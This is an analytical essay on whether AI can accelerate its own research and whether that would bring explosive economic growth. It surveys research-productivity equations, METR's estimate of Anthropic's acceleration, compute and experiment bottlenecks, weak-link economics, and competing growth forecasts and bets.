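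The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, but λ is supposed to capture duplicated work, which would make progress less than double. If λ were 1 and β were still 1.01, the acceleration would disappear, although limiting λ would probably change the estimate of β too.

Some omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates cover the initial training of a model and ignore later improvements, such as teaching it to use tools. They also count researchers without regard to quality, but many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

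The equation must also stop working at some point. In Chan's example, the nine doublings take 17 months, and the infinitely many doublings after them would take less than two months more. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such growth to run into obstacles and bend into an S-curve, as it usually does in nature. They add that nobody knows where on the curve the obstacles begin. Growth that levelled off after a thousandfold improvement would still transform the field.

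### Is the feedback strong enough today?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Gaining a point on the index takes about 15% more software efficiency. In recent years, research effort and software efficiency have each roughly tripled annually, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The feedback from AI to research therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

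Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. AI was barely helping programmers then. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point, well short of the threshold. To reach it, Claude would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

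Even the 9% is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' impressions, and in METR's 2025 trial programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and AI's contribution per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but could be soon.

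### Experiments need computers and time

The main objection to all these models is that research takes more than thought. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 was used for the final training of its products. The rest was used mostly for experiments.

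If a research project takes ten days, with two spent on thinking and coding and eight on running experiments, even an AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only cut it to eight days, making research 25% faster.

Ignoring this limit leads to absurd results. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to do the work of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. They divide the ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) that the company can generate in a day by the 500,000 that a model uses on a day's research task. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people and λ were 0.75, progress would become 1,000 times as fast. A year's advances would then take less than nine hours, even though training a single leading model can take three months.

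How much the limit matters depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. If researchers can learn what works from small models, they can test many more ideas on the same chips. They already do this to some extent, but some methods work well only at large scale. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on companies' spending to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

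Time is a separate constraint. Ord shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless the time between one AI and its successor shrinks towards zero. If each generation took three months, there would be only five or six generations in Chan's 17 months, and each would have to be about three times as efficient as the last. That isn't impossible, and companies can also shorten the time between generations by repeatedly improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch. But at some point that time can't get any shorter, and Ord expects the most explosive phase to end there.

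### Do AI breakthroughs wear out faster?

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research may be using up its supply of new ideas. They examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each noun in the abstracts as an idea. A noun counted as established if at least ten papers used it in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status.

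Three breakthroughs each raised the number of ideas the field could sustain: the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer design behind today's chatbots in 2017, and large language models after 2022. But some years after each of the first two, the number of ideas in use fell below that limit. The drop was small after AlexNet and steep after the Transformer. The number already seems to be turning down again in the period of large language models, though Lu and colleagues say they have too few years of data to be sure.

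Their explanation is that success in one area draws researchers into it. AI grew from 40% of computer-science papers in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, and more than half of all researchers who changed field moved into it. If breakthroughs depend on combining ideas that are currently neglected, a field where everyone works on the popular ones will produce fewer breakthroughs.

The evidence for crowding is stronger than the evidence for exhaustion. A word can disappear from abstracts because a better method replaced the one it named, which is progress. AI companies also publish less of their best work than they used to. The sample of papers ends in 2025, so it misses AI's run of mathematical discoveries in 2026. AI's abilities were still improving, regardless of the trend in nouns.

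Crowding matters for the research equation because it lowers λ. Ten million copies of the same AI may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of leading models from four companies, whose errors on chemistry and physics were strongly correlated, at above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect a higher λ for AI than for people. Among people, λ looks low partly because the most talented become researchers first and later recruits are weaker, as Ekerdt and Wu found, whereas every copy of an AI is equally able.

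### How much faster is AI research already?

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

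METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

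Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also covers tasks with clear answers, where AI was already advancing fastest.

A doubled pace is still remarkable. In August 2025 METR had asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The typical expert gave it a 20% chance, and the typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent record at prediction, gave it 8%. Within about a year, the pace had doubled at one company, though on a different measure.

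But a doubling doesn't show that feedback has passed the threshold. A company that hired more good researchers would also speed up, then slow down again as ideas got harder to find. The test is whether the pace keeps rising without continually adding people and chips, and Anthropic has been adding both. METR sees no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

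Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI's share took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go about 35% faster (1 / 0.74). The gain could be smaller, because people have to check what AI produces, and the easiest tasks to hand over may not be the ones that hold research back. OpenAI says its staff use AI in almost every part of the company, but its GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

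If computing power limits research, AI can help most by making better decisions about what to try, because wasting fewer experiments produces more progress from the same chips. Anthropic compared the decisions Claude and human researchers made in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

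Those percentages show how often Claude's decisions were better, but not how much better they were or how much computing power they would save. They also don't show whether Mythos Preview would do as well at choosing a year-long research programme. When Epoch tried AI on its own work, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempt, which is a reason for caution.

Together, these measurements make it likely that AI has sped up AI research substantially, perhaps by half or more at Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence about whether the feedback can sustain itself.

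### From AI research to laboratories

Even if research feedback fades, AI could still speed up the rest of science because companies are adding so much computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They start from the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 22-fold, assuming the pace of progress rises with research effort to the power λ = 0.75. Research effort must then grow by 40% a year, because ideas would also get harder to find ten times as quickly. Together, the initial jump and ten years of growth multiply research effort by about 600.

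Human research effort would take more than 150 years to grow that much. By their estimate, AI research effort has recently been growing about 25-fold a year, as models became more efficient and companies bought more chips. In their conservative case, it grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the equation, that growth would produce roughly 300 years' worth of progress, even with β at 2.4, which is far too high for feedback to sustain itself.

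The calculation is right if research is only thinking, but many experiments have to be done in sequence, and a million extra researchers can't make cells grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which each extra researcher helps less, so the rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes technology advance a little more than ten times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case is no longer clear once they account for this.

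They reply that abundant thought would lead to much better experiments, and that simulation can replace some of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, work that would have taken laboratories decades. They also argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation could keep the average rate of progress high even if medicine made no progress. This argument is less convincing, because their β comes from TFP, and making a century's progress in mathematics in ten years would add little to TFP until somebody used it to make something.

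Current evidence fits this division between theory and experiment. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and instructions to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the work they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. In a sixth area, which needed a laboratory, the agents could only propose experiments, which nobody has run.

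Checking has become a bottleneck even in theoretical work. Computers can check a formal proof, but not whether a result is new or worth having. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

More papers also don't guarantee faster science. Castellacci and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, in which researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't. AI probably didn't triple anyone's output, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. The analysis also found that the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6% as they moved towards areas with plenty of data.

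Falling costs will help both theorists and experimenters. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends hold. At that rate, AI work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten, even without a further breakthrough. A university could then afford AI work that only the richest companies can buy now. It would still have to pay for microscopes, materials and technicians, and in medicine it would still have to wait for clinical trials.

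## Would faster technology bring faster economic growth?

Faster technology would probably bring faster economic growth, but as long as people have to do some essential work, the economy will speed up much less than AI does. If machines could do all of that work, the richest countries might grow faster than any country ever has. Economists and AI developers disagree about how soon that could happen.

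### The range of forecasts

Dario Amodei says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that growth could reach 30% a year or more within a decade. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas quote both and reply that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. That is still more than double the growth rate of American output per person, which has been about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

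Moll and Imas advise readers to decide how much richer people will be in 15 years and work out the growth rate from that. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. Growing tenfold in that time requires 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its original size.

| Annual growth | Size of the economy after 15 years | Who has suggested it |
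|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | Roughly the historical average |
| 4–5% | 1.8 to 2.1 times | Moll and Imas |
| 10–15% | 4 to 8 times | Amodei |
| 30% | 51 times | Aschenbrenner |

The slower growth is at first, the faster it has to be later to double the economy in 15 years. If it stays at 2% for the first five years, it has to average about 6% for the next ten.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three scenarios for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, but don't say which is most likely. Annual economic growth reaches 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%. In the fastest scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Charles Jones, whose research equation underlies much of the debate about AI and science, became an Anthropic employee in June 2026.

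The best-known low forecast is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, that firms could profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, and that they would save about 14% of its cost:

*0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066*

Total factor productivity (TFP) would therefore rise by 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, says such a gain would be nice but perhaps too small to notice. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel repeated the calculation in 2024 with different assumptions and got 0.7 percentage points a year.

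Acemoglu's inputs are now outdated. He based his estimates of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, whereas today's models can work for hours without help. He also assumed that AI wouldn't transform science within the decade. According to *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he agreed in October 2026 that current models had "impressive capabilities", but argued that companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence.

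But even much better AI doesn't produce double-digit annual growth by his method. If firms automated 40% of all work and saved 40% of its cost, output would rise by 16% in a decade, or 1.5% a year. The method leaves out what people do with the savings, such as building more AI, and forecasts of explosive growth depend on that. His forecast could still turn out to be close, since national TFP growth has barely sped up.

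### Weak links

A weak link is a step that nobody can speed up, so it limits the output of the whole process. Suppose an architect's office spends 100 hours on each house, 80 on drawings and calculations and 20 on visiting the site and negotiating with the client. If AI makes the 80 hours free, the staff can spend all their time on the other 20 and finish five houses in the time one used to take. A cleverer AI adds nothing more unless it can also do some of the remaining 20 hours. The most that output can rise is

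*1 / share of the work that AI can't speed up or replace*

Automating 80% of the work allows a fivefold rise, 90% a tenfold rise and 99% a hundredfold rise. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few steps.

Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Computing is the best evidence that it applies to whole economies. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as observing that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Someone who had known in 1970 how much computers would improve might well have forecast explosive economic growth.

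Over time, weak links also take up more of the economy. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s with the example of live music. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in 1800, but they could take other jobs, so their pay has to keep up with wages in industries that have become more productive. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods.

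Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half making goods and half caring for people, and everyone wants the two in equal amounts. Goods workers become 10% more productive each year and carers don't improve, so total output grows by 5% a year at first. After about 24 years a goods worker makes ten times as much as before, so nine workers can make all the goods people want and the other 91 provide care. Output has risen by only 82%, and growth has fallen to 0.9% a year, although goods workers are still becoming 10% more productive each year.

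If AI makes software and accounting almost free, people will probably spend a smaller share of their income on them. Further improvements in both will then add little to measured growth.

### What past automation suggests about AI

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this idea to study American growth since 1950. In its model, every industry consists of tasks, each done by people or by machines. A firm switches to a machine when it becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

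They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already used, the country would have missed 87% of its growth in total factor productivity through 2023.

These figures rest on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If firms automated tasks at half the rate this implied, the estimated minimum advantage of machines across private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

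To estimate what AI could add, they ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at part of the economy's work and nothing else changed:

*output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))*

Here, s is the share of GDP that people now spend on that work. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible, as with left and right shoes, and when σ is 1, the gain becomes infinite.

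| Work that AI makes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of GDP) | Output up 0.9% | Up 2% | Up 6% |
| Half of all paid work (a third of GDP) | Up 19% | Up 50% | Up 3.4-fold |
| 80% of GDP | Doubles | Up 5-fold | Up 125-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and for large changes the result depends almost entirely on that choice. The calculation also leaves out the work displaced workers would do next. If AI took over half of all paid work and the displaced workers moved into the other half, the labour available for that half would roughly double, and output would rise well beyond the figures in the table.

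The full model adds research, which AI can also automate, and allows growth to produce further growth. If machines improve at the rate they have across private business since 1950, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. That is impossible in a real economy, so the model is no longer a useful guide at that point. This faster scenario also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the economy isn't on that path yet.

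These results come from a March 2026 draft, and critics think even the fast version is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites a later version, in which the model's fastest growth in 2040 is 13%, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to happen sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that inventors would focus on the bottlenecks. This is a good objection, because automating a task that holds up the whole economy would be very profitable, and AI would make it cheaper to try. But construction and nursing have been expensive bottlenecks for decades, and high prices alone haven't produced machines that can do the work.

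### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, that AI could speed up economic growth. For most of history, he argues, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, so growth sped up over the centuries. In the late 1800s, families in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI could restore the loop if people could turn extra output into extra AI workers.

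In an ordinary economy, adding machines brings diminishing returns because nobody is free to run them. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter. But if machines can do all the work, doubling the machines doubles the output. Growth then follows a simple rule:

*growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year*

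Suppose a country invests 20% of its output, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The economy grows by 5% a year (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05), and a shortage of workers never slows it. If the price of machines halves, each dollar of them produces a dollar a year and growth rises to 15%. If the country then doubles its investment to 40% of output, growth reaches 35%. Better technology keeps raising output per dollar, and because AI would also do the research, growth could keep accelerating.

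Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at Epoch AI, examined nine objections to this argument, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth, and that AI able to broadly replace human labour could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast. The economists Trammell and Korinek describe the argument's two parts as capital that can "self-replicate" and capital that can "self-improve".

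The economic logic is sound if the premise holds, and Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows it. But nobody knows what a machine that could replace any worker would cost. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* acknowledges that it is very uncertain how much computing power such a machine would need and how much a robotic body would add to the cost. If each dollar yielded 25 cents of output, the economy in the example wouldn't grow at all.

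The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in assumptions can overturn the result. If something that people can't manufacture, such as land, accounts for even a tenth of production, doubling everything else raises output by 87% instead of 100%. Growth then slows as the economy expands, unless technology improves fast enough to compensate. Erdil and Besiroglu think technology would improve fast enough, so the disagreement is again about how hard ideas are to find.

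In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Matt Clancy in Asterisk, Besiroglu points out that growth is much faster today than before the Industrial Revolution, and probably sped up after the invention of farming too. Countries catching up with the most advanced economies have also often grown by more than 10% a year. This shows that a country can build factories, roads and power stations at that pace, though not that anyone can invent so quickly. Clancy replies that economists should trust a model's simplifications less the further they take it from the conditions it was built for.

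### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits soon.

To speed up economic growth, AI would have to automate work quickly and throughout the economy. In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks. An optimist can reply that factories took decades to adapt to electricity because a motor couldn't redesign a factory, whereas AI can help a firm reorganise. New firms built around AI could also take customers from slower ones. That is plausible in software and finance, but less so in hospitals and schools, where new competitors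 need permission to open and much of the work is physical.

People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects the opposite, because he thinks richer people will want more goods and services whose value depends on the human who provides them. Optimists could answer with the economist Pascual Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck work, without which output can't keep growing, and supplementary work, which growth doesn't require. If machines can run the mines, power stations and laboratories, output may keep growing even if audiences insist on human musicians. But which work is a bottleneck depends partly on people's tastes. If people would give up almost any amount of factory goods for a human nurse, nursing will limit growth even if a robot could do it.

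Faster technology brings faster growth only if firms invest enough to produce the extra output and someone buys it. In Korinek and colleagues' fastest scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, so many households would have less to spend. But the lost income would go to the owners of AI, who could spend it or invest it in more machines, and governments could tax and redistribute some of it. Investment is the harder condition to meet. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, automation produces growth of either 11.7% or 2.2% a year depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Diane Coyle of Cambridge University writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that nearly all studies are about how much AI will raise productivity,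 and few are about what the higher productivity will be for.

AI will speed up growth only if AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner while delaying its benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link, such as the financial system. The optimists have the stronger case if attacks do only temporary damage. To lower average annual growth over a decade from 12% to 10%, attacks would have to permanently destroy about a sixth of the economy's output. AI can also find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A frightening attack could still slow growth indirectly if governments responded by restricting AI.

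The last assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively. The evidence that AI has begun to speed up research is much better for AI research than for biology or engineering. But growth could reach double digits, at least for a while, even if this assumption is wrong. In the machine economy described above, cheap machines and ordinary investment were enough for 15% growth. Moll and Imas themselves get a similar result, a temporary growth explosion, from a textbook model in which capital replaces labour.

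A forecast that depends on five conditions is usually less likely to be right than it seems. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being met, all five would be met only 17% of the time. They aren't independent, though, because AI good enough to automate research would also make rapid automation elsewhere more likely.

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that he and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. At these stakes, both sides break even on average if MacAskill's side has a 20% chance of winning.

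Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about growth, because he would win even if growth reached 10% a year, which would be revolutionary. Still, the terms of the bet show how much expectations have risen. Five years earlier, Brynjolfsson and Gordon were betting on whether productivity growth would average more than 1.8%.

### Is past stagnation a good guide to AI?

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree widely, even when researchers reward them for finding agreement, because they start from different beliefs about the world and not just about AI. Many economists start from 150 years of steady growth, during which neither electricity nor computers permanently raised the growth rate above 2%. People who expect a sharp break in history think that record describes only one era.

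Growth also depends on the kind of technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity while people adopt it and then stops adding to growth. General-purpose technologies, such as the electric dynamo, and tools for making discoveries, such as the microscope, have longer-lasting effects. AI could be both, although scientists have had microscopes for four centuries and still had to do the thinking themselves.

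Whether the slowdown since 1970 is a good guide to growth with AI depends on what caused it. If growth slowed because ideas got harder to find and the supply of researchers couldn't keep up, AI that replaces researchers would remove the shortage, and the slowdown would be a poor guide to the future. If the causes were slow adoption, building restrictions and the shift of spending towards services, they would remain even with an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers. The computer boom of 1996–2004 fits the second explanation, since it ended even though computers kept improving.

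The economist Oded Galor (2026), in *The Third Great Transition*, argues that steady growth may be misleading. In his theory, AI becomes more capable each year while productivity growth stays the same, until AI can innovate without people. Growth then moves to a much higher rate or accelerates indefinitely, a change he compares to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The weakness of this hypothesis is that steady productivity growth fits it just as well as the view that AI will never matter much. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation has the same problem, because growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep 3% of tasks.

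The historical record is therefore good evidence about AI as long as people remain essential to research and production, as they still are. It includes no technology that could do this work without them. Productivity statistics may give little warning that people are becoming less essential, so a better early sign would be AI taking over the tasks that still limit progress in everything else, such as choosing research questions, running laboratory experiments and building things on site.
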